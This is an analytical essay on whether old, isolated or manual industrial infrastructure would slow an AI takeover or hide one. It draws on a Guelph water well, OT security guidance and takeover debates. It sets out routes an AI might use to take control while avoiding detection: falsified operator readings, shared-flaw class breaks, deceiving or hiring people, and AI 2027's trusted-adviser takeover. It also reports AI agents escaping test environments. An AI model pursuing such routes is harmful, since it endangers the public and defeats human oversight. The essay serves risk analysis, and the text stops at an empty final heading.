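# Legacy and air-gapped infrastructure in AI takeover scenarios

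## How industrial control systems work and why their age matters

Industrial control systems are the controllers, sensors, networks and operator screens that run physical processes in power stations, waterworks and factories. They are part of a wider class called operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, payroll and customer records. An OT failure can leave a town without water, whereas an IT failure causes people to lose information or time.

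Much industrial control equipment is decades old. Some of it has no internet connection, and some works only when a person operates it by hand. This matters to the study of AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, because such power would presumably have to extend to physical things at some point. Its reach could range from disruption (stopping or damaging infrastructure) to operation (running it for the AI system's own ends) to self-sufficiency (maintaining it without people, including spare parts and repairs). Old equipment might obstruct an AI system at any of these levels, or it might give the system a place to work unobserved.

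Water systems are a convenient example because their machinery is simple and the threat to them is current. In July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems with equipment exposed to the internet and caused some disruption, according to a count by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026).

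### One pump in Guelph

The Emma Street Well in Guelph, Ontario, dates from 1931 and supplies about 35 litres of drinking water a second to a system that serves 140,000 people. The city's water utility upgraded it in 2018. *New Control System and HMI Screens for a Municipal Ground Water Well* (Nasby, 2020), written by the utility's specialist in control systems and their security, describes the result almost screen by screen.

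Engineers commonly picture a plant's network as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model. The table follows the version in joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), published in December 2025 by CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). The right-hand column applies the model to a municipal well.

| Level | What sits there | At the well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Field devices | Level probe, flowmeter, chlorine analysers, pump motor |
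| 1 | Local controllers | The controller in the pump station's panel |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator screens and alarms |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Process records and daily flow reports |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, billing, email |

At the lowest level of the system, a pressure probe hangs in the well below the waterline. The pressure rises with the depth of water above the probe, which converts it into a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps on a wire. Similar instruments measure flow and pressure at the pump's outlet, and chlorine further along. The signals at this level are only currents, not commands. Only a technician at the well with a meter could inspect the probe's current directly, while everyone higher up sees a number relayed by another device.

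The wire ends at a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic pattern as a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor sends a measurement, the controller uses it and a target value to calculate a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the correction. At Emma, the PLC controls chlorine dosing this way, reading the flow and adjusting the dosing pump to hold a target dose. It controls the well pump more simply, by keeping a "run" signal on for as long as the pump should run. If the PLC faults or loses power, the signal drops out and the pump stops.

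A run command at this level moves water almost at once. Someone in the building could see the command on the control panel's touchscreen. The PLC's program also compares the pump's state with the command, and a pump that starts without one sets off an "uncommanded start" alarm. Interlocks are rules that stop the pump and keep it stopped until an operator resets it. One trips when the water level stays more than 37 metres below the top of the well for 30 seconds, and another trips when the pump is running but hardly any water comes out. Most of these checks run in the same controller that issues the commands, so they work well against faults such as a jammed pump but are less dependable against someone who can rewrite the controller's program.

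Operators can monitor and control the well remotely through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that covers equipment spread over many sites. Guelph's system links 35 facilities and about 55 PLCs over a private fibre-optic network, with two data centres and 15 stations around the city where staff can open the screens. Most values refresh every two seconds. To start the pump remotely, an operator switches it to manual, clicks "Start" and confirms in a dialogue box. SCADA then sends the command to the PLC, which starts the pump. Staff at any station could notice the pump's icon turn from red to green, and three logging systems record process data.

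Staff might not notice an unauthorised change. They work from eight to four on weekdays. Outside those hours the alarm system calls out an operator, and the utility allows two hours for a response to an uncommanded start. The operators' screens also show only what the PLCs report. NIST's list of possible OT incidents includes false information sent to operators to disguise an unauthorised change.

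Above SCADA is the business network, whose users generally want totals and don't need to start a pump. Even so, this network often has a path to the control system. NIST's worked example of a SCADA system gives the corporate network access to every control centre, and in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), several US agencies warn that the growing connection between IT and OT opens new ways in. A command from an office computer should not affect the pump. If one did, office staff would probably see at most an odd figure in the next day's production report. CISA and ASD's ACSC place language models mostly at these upper levels, so an AI system in ordinary use would start several layers away from the motor.

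### Hand switches, safety systems and air gaps

Guelph requires a physical Hand-Off-Auto switch, or an equivalent, on every pump and motorised valve. In Auto, the PLC controls the pump. In Hand or Off, PLC commands have no effect and the person at the switch controls the pump. An alarm alerts operators when a switch has been out of Auto for 30 minutes. Other utilities also keep a manual option. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) describes an American water authority that found intruders targeting one of its PLCs, took the system offline and switched to manual operation. CISA knew of no risk to the town's water.

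When the pump is run by hand, most of the interlocks in Emma's PLC program no longer apply. The emergency stop still works, and so does a hardwired chlorine interlock, which trips on a signal from an analyser in any pump mode. That interlock is a small example of a safety system, a separate controller or mechanical device that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants have much larger ones, with their own sensors, logic and valves. According to NIST, designers historically air-gapped safety systems from the rest of the control system. Some modern versions exchange data with the control system, and a few vendors sell control and safety functions in one device.

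An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and other networks. The Emma well doesn't have one. It uses a private fibre link, with a wireless backup that takes over within 45 seconds if the cable breaks, and anyone who gets onto that private network is on the same network as the pump. If the utility removed both links, the well would have an air gap. The PLC could probably keep the pump running, since Emma's normal mode is one that Guelph calls "Just Run", but staff could no longer monitor or stop the pump remotely.

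The PLC is a legacy system, meaning equipment or software still in use after its maker has stopped supporting it or newer technology has superseded it. Guelph had already chosen newer hardware as its standard for new sites, but it kept the old controller at Emma and rewrote only the software, because the device was sound and not due for replacement for another ten years. Other parts of the station also showed their age. Contractors had to label undocumented wiring and correct inconsistencies in the pump starter, and staff checked the drawings by highlighting every wire on paper. The utility's 35 sites all differ slightly, and Nasby thought it unreasonable to expect operators to remember the piping at each.

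Equipment can also become obsolete because its owner, for operational reasons, leaves known weaknesses in place even though an update exists. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, calls this "self-established obsolescence". A controller can therefore be legacy in practice while its maker still supports it.

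### How this differs from office computing

NIST estimates that an office computer lasts three to five years. OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and CISA's 2026 guidance refers to lifecycles of decades. A controller that a water utility buys today may still be switching pumps in the 2040s.

During that time there are few chances to change anything, because restarting a controller can stop the process it runs. NIST notes that owners must often schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and that both the vendor and the owner should test a software update thoroughly before it is installed. Some OT runs on operating systems that no longer get updates. CISA warns that on many legacy systems even an active security scan, which is routine on an office network, could interrupt the process.

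OT also has different security priorities from office IT, where the main concerns are leaks and corrupted records. For OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and security staff usually rank secrecy below keeping the system correct and available. Guelph's water towers running dry, for example, would matter far more than a stranger learning their water level. These priorities make a security measure harder to justify if it might delay a command or lock out an operator in an emergency.

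These priorities show most clearly in how the devices communicate. A protocol is an agreed format for messages between machines, and many industrial protocols have no authentication, meaning no check that a message comes from the sender it names. Tomáš Foltýn, in WeLiveSecurity's *Cybersecurity for the long haul* (June 2026), explains that this seemed acceptable two or three decades ago because the machines had no link to IT networks, so nothing untrusted could reach them. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, anyone who gets onto such a network today can, in many plants, pose as a legitimate device or alter messages in transit without detection.

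Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors about why they don't use them. Their reasons included the expense, since upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did. They also feared that old devices would take too long to check cryptographic signatures, because some protective messages in electrical equipment have to arrive within 3 milliseconds. Given how long the devices last, WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) predicts that the industry will be working around insecure protocols for decades.

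Missing authentication lets false commands through. It also makes the log unreliable, since a forged "start" may look the same as an operator's.

### The brake claim and the blind-spot claim

The brake claim is that old, disconnected or manual infrastructure would slow or prevent an AI system's physical control. The strongest argument for it is that software cannot turn a hand valve or send a command down a cable that doesn't exist. At every such site, an AI system would need a person or a robot on the spot, plus knowledge of that site's wiring and piping. One mid-sized Canadian city has 35 water facilities that all differ. Doing this at many sites would take time, which people could use to respond.

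The blind-spot claim is that the same infrastructure gives an AI system weak points where its actions would go unnoticed. In the strongest form of the claim, an intruder has almost nothing to evade on a controller that keeps few logs, accepts any well-formed command and never gets a patch. The people in charge may not be looking, either. Foltýn describes how people come to trust a machine that has run for years with almost no problems, so they feel no need to scrutinize it.

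These sound like opposites, and it is tempting to treat evidence for one as evidence against the other. They are answers to different questions. The brake claim is about reach, or how likely an AI system is to get to the equipment at all. The blind-spot claim is about detection, or how likely people are to notice once it has. The chance of an unnoticed action is the product of the two:

P(unnoticed action) = P(reach) × P(unnoticed, given reach)

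Removing the network links at a site like Emma would lower the first factor and raise the second, because the same cable that could carry a hostile command also carries readings to the operators. In an invented example, if an AI system has a 20% chance of reaching a connected plant and a 10% chance of going unnoticed there, the product is 2%. Isolating the plant might cut the chance of reaching it to 2% but raise the chance of going unnoticed to 80%, which gives a product of 1.6%, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the isolation is slightly less complete than the owner believes and the chance of reaching the plant is actually 4%, the product is 3.2%, which is worse than for the connected plant.

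The formula leaves out harm that people notice too late to prevent. This is a serious omission for disruption, because an AI system might not care who finds out afterwards. The formula correctly treats isolation as separate from age, since a new controller can be air-gapped and a thirty-year-old one can be on the public internet with few logs to reveal an intrusion.

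## How much physical control a takeover would need

An AI system that only had to black out a city, no matter which, could choose among thousands of substations. If it had to keep the power on at one particular data centre, it would need daily use of the power plants and lines that feed that building. Old or disconnected equipment is a much bigger obstacle to keeping the power on than to causing a blackout. People who disagree about AI takeover often have different cases in mind, so they can misunderstand each other about whether infrastructure matters.

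### What each degree of control requires

Disruption requires the least physical control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. A town whose pumps have stopped has lost control of its water supply, even if the AI system that stopped them could never have run them. The AI system has to reach the pumps only once, and if it isn't targeting a particular town, it can pick whichever waterworks is easiest to get into.

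It isn't obvious how disruption alone leads to power, though. A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, suggested that a rogue AI could misdirect drivers through a navigation service or ship drones out of an automated warehouse. Lee had trouble seeing how traffic jams and consumer drones would lead to world takeover. The reader replied that an AI system might seek only influence, and could gain some by making it harder for certain people to vote or reach meetings. That would be a serious harm, but it would fall well short of decisive power over human affairs.

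Operation means getting a plant to do what the AI system needs for as long as it needs it. The AI system can no longer choose whichever site is easiest to break into. If a data centre draws its power from one substation, breaking into a different one doesn't help. The AI system also has to keep control while the plant's staff, who can often switch pumps and valves to manual at the panel, try to take it back. Late detection therefore helps the AI system less than it does in disruption, because staff may still be able to regain control an hour after losing it, whereas they can only repair damage from sabotage that has already happened. An AI system operating a plant could leave repairs, fuel deliveries and spare parts to people, as plant owners do now.

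The idea of self-sufficiency comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Her *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population would have to maintain and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. This definition covers almost all of the industrial economy that supports computing.

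Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They would need to be self-sufficient if they were going to kill everyone, because otherwise no one would be left to do those tasks.

### RAND's extinction study

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considered only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation didn't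 count if some people survived it.

The researchers then examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule out extinction from pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so an AI system would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

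Heating the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis, because industry can already make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team called this a true extinction threat but thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental. An AI system would have to coordinate chemical production on an enormous scale and hide both the production and its purpose.

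In all three cases, the team concluded that an AI system could not cause extinction without four things: the objective of doing so, access to the key physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. They also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

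Two of these requirements concern infrastructure. Access to key physical systems mostly means operating them, since a chemical plant has to run for a long time to produce anything on that scale. Survival without maintainers means self-sufficiency, which AI would need because killing everyone would take a long time. Follow-up actions would have to continue after society had begun to collapse, and by then, the report says, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

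RAND's study of extinction is careful, but it is less informative about takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed for whatever it did next.

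The comparison slightly overstates the AI system's position, because Germany had an army in the Netherlands and could supply it. Still, the main point seems right. An AI system that rules over people can keep the maintainers at work, so RAND's fourth requirement doesn't apply until much later, if ever. RAND's team chose the narrower question on purpose.

### When AI systems could do without people

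In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee estimate how far away AI self-sufficiency is. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is about 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra are closer on software than these numbers suggest. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary cognitive abilities within a decade, but he doubts that they would have enough robot bodies. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful yet, and the two disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the main limitation is the robots' brains, in which case better AI would make existing machines much more valuable. Lee points to the hardware, especially the hands. A human hand has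 a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing, even though dancing looks more difficult.

Lee also worries about repair. Six years before the debate, he visited a company called Starship, whose wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He blames some combination of engineering work, human maintenance and thin profit margins. A humanoid robot is far more complicated than a wheeled delivery robot. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, owners will probably prefer a simple fixed machine and a person who carries the parts to it.

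Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra asked whether a clear trend of annual doubling would change his mind. If production of useful robots started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, there would be about 10 million after ten years, assuming none broke down. That would be enough for Cotra's forecast, since she thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but it is far short of Lee's figures. Much of their disagreement is about how many bodies are necessary.

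Cotra and Lee also disagree about how few people could keep the world's AI systems running. Cotra guesses that tens of millions do so now. She can imagine this falling to thousands, with robots doing nearly everything and people filling the gaps. Lee can't imagine so few being enough, because the gaps are in so many places. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be at that mine for the remaining 1%. His other examples include replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces.

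Old infrastructure supports Lee's case here. Contractors in Guelph had to label undocumented wiring at a single well, and a repair robot there would have had to cope with the same wiring. But an AI population with no people to look after could let most drinking-water wells fail. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI and count the people it needs. Such a map would also show which old sites matter. She thinks the count matters for takeover well before it reaches zero, because once thousands or hundreds of people would be enough, coerced workers or willing defectors could fill those roles.

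Lee's last obstacle is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't easily write down. He argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know how to deal with the problems of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that future AI systems may learn quickly enough to work from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee had already argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that even very fast thinkers must wait for physical tests. For example, a million AI systems could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build it and see if it flew.

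Neither forecast rests on much direct evidence. Hiroshi Yamakawa took a more systematic approach, using language models to rate the difficulty of each technology needed for self-maintenance. He found that full self-sustainability could take more than a century at current technology levels, though human help could speed it up considerably. Since the ratings are the models' common-sense judgments, they probably shouldn't change anyone's view much. Cotra and Lee at least agree on tracking the number and quality of humanoid robots. Lee would also track their cost and how easily they can be repaired.

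Cotra also suggests that very capable AI systems might develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would bypass the argument about robots. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably work something out eventually, but he thinks this could take decades.

### What would happen if everyone died

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that an AI that did this would probably doom itself. Power plants need people to run them and replace broken parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key companies at each step.

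According to the essay, a superintelligent system might be able to work all this out for itself, but it wouldn't know that until it had tried, and an AI system with long-term goals would be risking them on untested skills. If it practised beforehand, people would be much more likely to notice, because it is easier to detect that an AI system is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than that it is lying about its goals. The AI system might instead persuade or enslave the people with the relevant skills, but there are a lot of them and they live all over the world.

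Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI system could survive with much less than this. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI system remains, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI system, and the robots build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, and Byrnes thinks chips could last for decades if kept cool and free of dust, so the AI system would have plenty of time to learn how to make new ones. It could also use slower, simpler manufacturing methods that no company would choose, because it wouldn't be competing on cost.

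His opponent in that exchange objected that the power grid would fail within days. Byrnes pointed out that the AI system in his scenario didn't use the grid, and the opponent then accepted that it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Other doubts are harder to answer. The scenario depends on a human-level AI system fitting on roughly one chip. If each robot needed thousands of chips, the salvage might run out before the factories were ready. Each robot built from scrap might also be clumsier than the robot that built it, while the original wore out.

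Byrnes has probably shown that self-sufficiency could start from something far smaller than today's industry, but not that an AI system could count on it, so relying on it would still be a gamble. An AI system that could safely wait until it had tested its own supply chain would have good reason to do so. It might not be able to wait safely if people were about to shut it down or a rival system was catching up. Old infrastructure has almost no bearing on Byrnes's scenario, because nobody is left to operate manual switches and the AI system needs the old plants only for parts.

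### Routes that need no break-in

Old equipment is mainly an obstacle to intruders, and an AI system might not need to break in. AI 2027, a detailed scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a takeover in which people voluntarily hand over nearly everything.

By the end of 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, an AI system called Agent-5 is advising senior American officials, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. It could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself useful instead. In 2028, fear of each other's weapons leads the United States and China to set up special economic zones, where AI does the planning and the governments waive ordinary regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers come for the high salaries, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality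 glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI systems turn on humanity only in 2030, when the robot economy can run without people.

The speed of this depends on factories that build more factories. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate that the zones could double their output in about a year without outside help, and faster while they trade with the rest of the economy. For comparison, they note that a car factory today takes less than a year to produce about its own weight in cars. Lee's worries about hands and elbow motors apply fully here, since the scenario assumes that superintelligent designers have solved those problems.

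Before AI 2027 appeared, Lee had raised a different objection to this sort of story. In Understanding AI, he asked what an AI system with a trillion dollars would do if it wanted an army. A large factory needs a permit in most of the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. This argument is persuasive against a secret build-up, but it applies much less to AI 2027, where the factories are public and the government wants them. Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed keeping weapons and key infrastructure out of its control.

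Governments might not hand over so much so quickly. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, doubts that anyone can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military and government structures that took decades to develop. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario that needs only one government, in which an AI system rules a single country through human figureheads and builds its robot economy there. The essay suggests that this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It concedes that an economy on that scale would be hard to hide and that other countries might attack it before it was finished.

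On a smaller scale, the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI system might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever physical tasks it needed. Lee is sceptical about persuasion, partly because an AI system starts with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face. He also thinks a company would soon tell its staff to stop answering a stranger who asked oddly specific questions. In AI 2027, the AI system avoids both problems by being a trusted adviser before it asks for anything.

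Old infrastructure hardly slows a takeover that relies on human staff and new factories. Software can't turn a hand valve, but an employee can turn it after receiving what looks like a normal instruction. New factories come with modern controls, and their owners want AI to run them. The old power stations and waterworks can keep running unchanged, with the same staff, and sell their output to the new factories. The zones in AI 2027 buy from the existing economy in this way until they are large enough to supply themselves. An old grid with little spare capacity might delay some of the construction, but it would delay any other fast-growing industry too. Workers at the old plants could obstruct an AI system only by refusing to cooperate, and they would have to refuse before the new factories could manage without them.

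### Any site or every site

For an AI system that does have to break in, the difference between disruption and the other two degrees of control is partly arithmetic. Suppose that it has a probability *p* of reaching each site, and that success at one site has no effect on its chances at another. Then:

P(at least one of *n* sites) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

P(all of *k* particular sites) = *p*ᵏ

The table applies these formulas to an AI system that needs any one of 100 sites, and to one that needs ten particular sites.

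| Chance of reaching each site | At least one of 100 | All of ten particular sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99.4% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | Almost 100% | About 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | About 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | About 90% |

If 95% of sites are out of reach, an AI system that only needs to disrupt something will almost certainly succeed, while one that needs ten particular plants has practically no chance. Isolating a few more sites barely changes the odds of disruption, but the odds of getting all ten plants depend heavily on how good the isolation is. Even if 90% of sites were reachable, the AI system would fail to get all ten about two times in three. The claim that isolated infrastructure acts as a brake on takeover is therefore much more plausible for operation and self-sufficiency than for disruption.

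Real requirements usually fall between these two columns, because an AI system may need one site of each kind. Suppose it needs ten kinds of plant and has an independent 5% chance of reaching any given site. With 100 interchangeable sites of every kind, its chance of getting at least one of each is about 94%. With 20 of every kind, the chance is about 1%. The chip supply chain would therefore limit a takeover much more than warehouses would, since each step has only a few key companies and they can't easily do each other's work.

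The 99.4% figure also assumes that the AI system can try all 100 sites without anyone stopping it. If, for illustration, each failed attempt carried a 10% chance of being caught, and being caught ended the campaign, the chance of eventually reaching a site would fall to about 34%. If poor monitoring cut the risk of being caught to 1% per failure, the chance of reaching a site would be about 84%. Detecting a failed attempt at one site can therefore protect the sites the AI has not yet tried.

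The weakest assumption here is that breaches at different plants are independent. Plants buy controllers from the same vendors and run the same software, so a flaw that gives an attacker access to one plant may work at many others. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier gives this as a reason to worry about AI and robots. He notes that they affect the world physically and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one discovery defeats every system of a given type.

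Even a small chance of a flaw shared by every site makes it much more likely that an AI system could reach many sites at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shared flaw that opens every site, and otherwise the system has about a 3% chance at each site independently. The average chance per site is still 5%. Compared with independent sites at 5% each, the chance of reaching at least one of 100 falls only from 99.4% to about 96%, but the chance of reaching all of ten particular sites rises from 1 in 10 trillion to about 1 in 50.

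New equipment could make the problem worse. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a rogue AI could take control of many robots at once by exploiting a vulnerability they share. They give the example of an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach that would disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. They add that repairs might be slow, because robots could by then be doing much of the repair work and few people would still be trained to do it.

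Older sites tend to differ more from one another, but they aren't necessarily independent. Guelph's 35 water facilities all have slightly different piping, so an intruder who understood one would still have something to learn about the next. But their controllers share a private network, and an intruder who got onto it might be able to reach all of them.

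## How air gaps work and how often they hold

An AI system that needed ten particular plants would have poor odds if most of them had no connection to other networks. It is hard to find out how many plants are isolated in this way, because owners use "air-gapped" for several different arrangements. *Common ICS Cybersecurity Myth #1*, a guide from an industry group called the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, advises owners to check whether their plant really has no outside connection or whether they only think of it as air-gapped because it is behind a firewall.

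### Hand valves, data diodes and firewalls

Equipment with no digital control, such as a hand valve or a relief valv​e that a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high, is the hardest for software to affect. In *Fully Operational*, her testimony to the US Congress, the journalist Kim Zetter (2025) recalls that people once operated industrial systems by hand, which kept those systems safe from remote attack. But if an operator sets a hand valve according to a number on a screen, anyone who can falsify the number can influence how the valve is set. Hand valves also keep no record of who turned them.

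A digital controller with no network connection still has a program that someone could change. If Guelph disconnected its Emma Street Well, a technician would still have to visit now and then to update the controller, and would probably plug in a laptop. Any malware on the laptop could then reach the controller. A system can also be off the internet without having an air gap. In July 2025, CISA issued an alert about a weakness in the radio link between the front and rear of American trains. According to Zetter, nobody could exploit it over the internet, but someone within radio range could send brake commands.

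A data diode passes data in one direction only. A plant with an outward-facing diode can send production figures to head office, but nothing can come back through it. In July 2026 guidance on isolation, CISA and ASD's ACSC rate diodes above ordinary network gateways, provided they are properly designed, configured and maintained. A badly installed diode can disrupt the plant, because some programs need a reply to what they send. Diodes avoid much of the trade-off between the brake claim and the blind-spot claim, since they make the plant harder to reach without cutting off the readings that might reveal an intrusion. Those readings could still be false, and a diode does not prevent an intrusion through the technician's laptop.

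A firewall filters a working connection, so commands can get through if the rules allow them, if the rules are badly written or if the firewall has a flaw. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, compare a plant that relies on this kind of barrier to a walled garden. The approach is practical because the old equipment inside doesn't have to be modified, but an intruder who gets past the wall finds devices with no defences of their own. Some owners install no separate barrier and divide one shared network by changing its settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC call such settings "minimally effective" and want owners to treat them as temporary. Under their definition of physical separation, the plant and office networks can't share even a switch or a repeater.

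| Arrangement | Can commands enter over a network? | Can readings leave over a network? | What else could bring in a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No digital control | No | No | A person or robot at the equipment |
| Digital control, no network connection | No | No | Visitors, laptops, removable media |
| Outward data diode | No | Yes | Visitors, laptops, removable media |
| Firewall | Yes, if the rules allow it or the firewall fails | Yes | Visitors, laptops, removable media |

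### How gaps close over time

Few owners set out to remove an air gap. According to Zetter, they digitised manual systems for efficiency and later connected many of them to the internet, for reasons ranging from regulatory requirements to convenience. Managers want production figures without sending someone to copy them down, and a manufacturer can diagnose a fault much faster if its engineers can log in. Rodda and Mavroudis cite a survey by the security company Fortinet in which 54% of businesses had remote access to their OT in 2024, up from 40% in 2022.

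Pump houses and substations often have no staff on site, and a cellular modem may be the only practical way to connect them. Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, reports in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) that CISA issued a warning after attackers disrupted water systems in July 2026. CISA said that operators, vendors and contractors install modems that may not appear in the owner's documentation or routine scans. A utility can therefore wrongly believe that a site is isolated.

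Connections also stay open after they are no longer needed. In 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's business network through a remote-access account that the company no longer used but had not disabled. Colonial said that it kept its business and pipeline networks separate, but it shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline, which supplies 45% of the fuel on the US East Coast, because its chief executive feared that the malware would spread from one network to the other. Zetter takes this as a sign that the company was less sure of the separation than it claimed.

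Even a plant with no network connection has to exchange files with the outside world. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance gives configuration files, software updates and files from contractors as examples. Staff have to carry these in on USB sticks or other removable media, so isolation makes infected media a bigger risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that isolation can also stop the machine that checks the media from getting updates.

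*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) describes how AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reached real organisations' systems from test environments that the two AI companies believed were closed. This is further evidence that people often assume isolation without checking it.

### What inspectors have found

Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's national cybersecurity centre, said that in hundreds of private-sector assessments his team had never found a plant's operating network separate from the company's business network. He said they found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance quotes him without a date, and the figures are probably more than ten years old. The number of connections matters because an intruder needs only one. If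 each of 11 connections had an independent 5% chance of being open to an intruder (an invented figure), the chance that at least one was open would be 43%.

Recent figures are less extreme, but they don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Dragos, an OT security company, found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its service reports (*OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*). Its briefing for manufacturers adds that half of its engagements turned up problems with remote access (Dragos, 2026). Owners may not be able to tell from their own records whether their networks are properly separated, since Dragos reported in slides from around 2020 that network diagrams were missing or wrong in 51% of the incidents it had investigated.

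All of these plants were clients of Dragos, which sells fixes for the problems it finds. Some had called Dragos because something had already gone wrong, so their security may be worse than average. But a company that can afford Dragos may well have better security than a small-town waterworks. "Poor separation" could also mean anything from a firewall with lax rules to no barrier at all.

Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Of these, 22% said their organisation had suffered an OT security incident in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. Intruders often entered through a third party's remote maintenance, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, an article on the same survey. Half of the incidents is only about 36 organisations,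 so the exact share is imprecise, but the finding fits the idea that many intruders use connections that somebody installed on purpose. Only 13% of organisations had fully implemented advanced controls on remote access, such as recording each session.

None of this evidence measures how often a real air gap holds, because inspectors mostly report on plants that turn out not to have one, and a plant whose air gap worked would usually have no incident to report.

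### What internet scans have found

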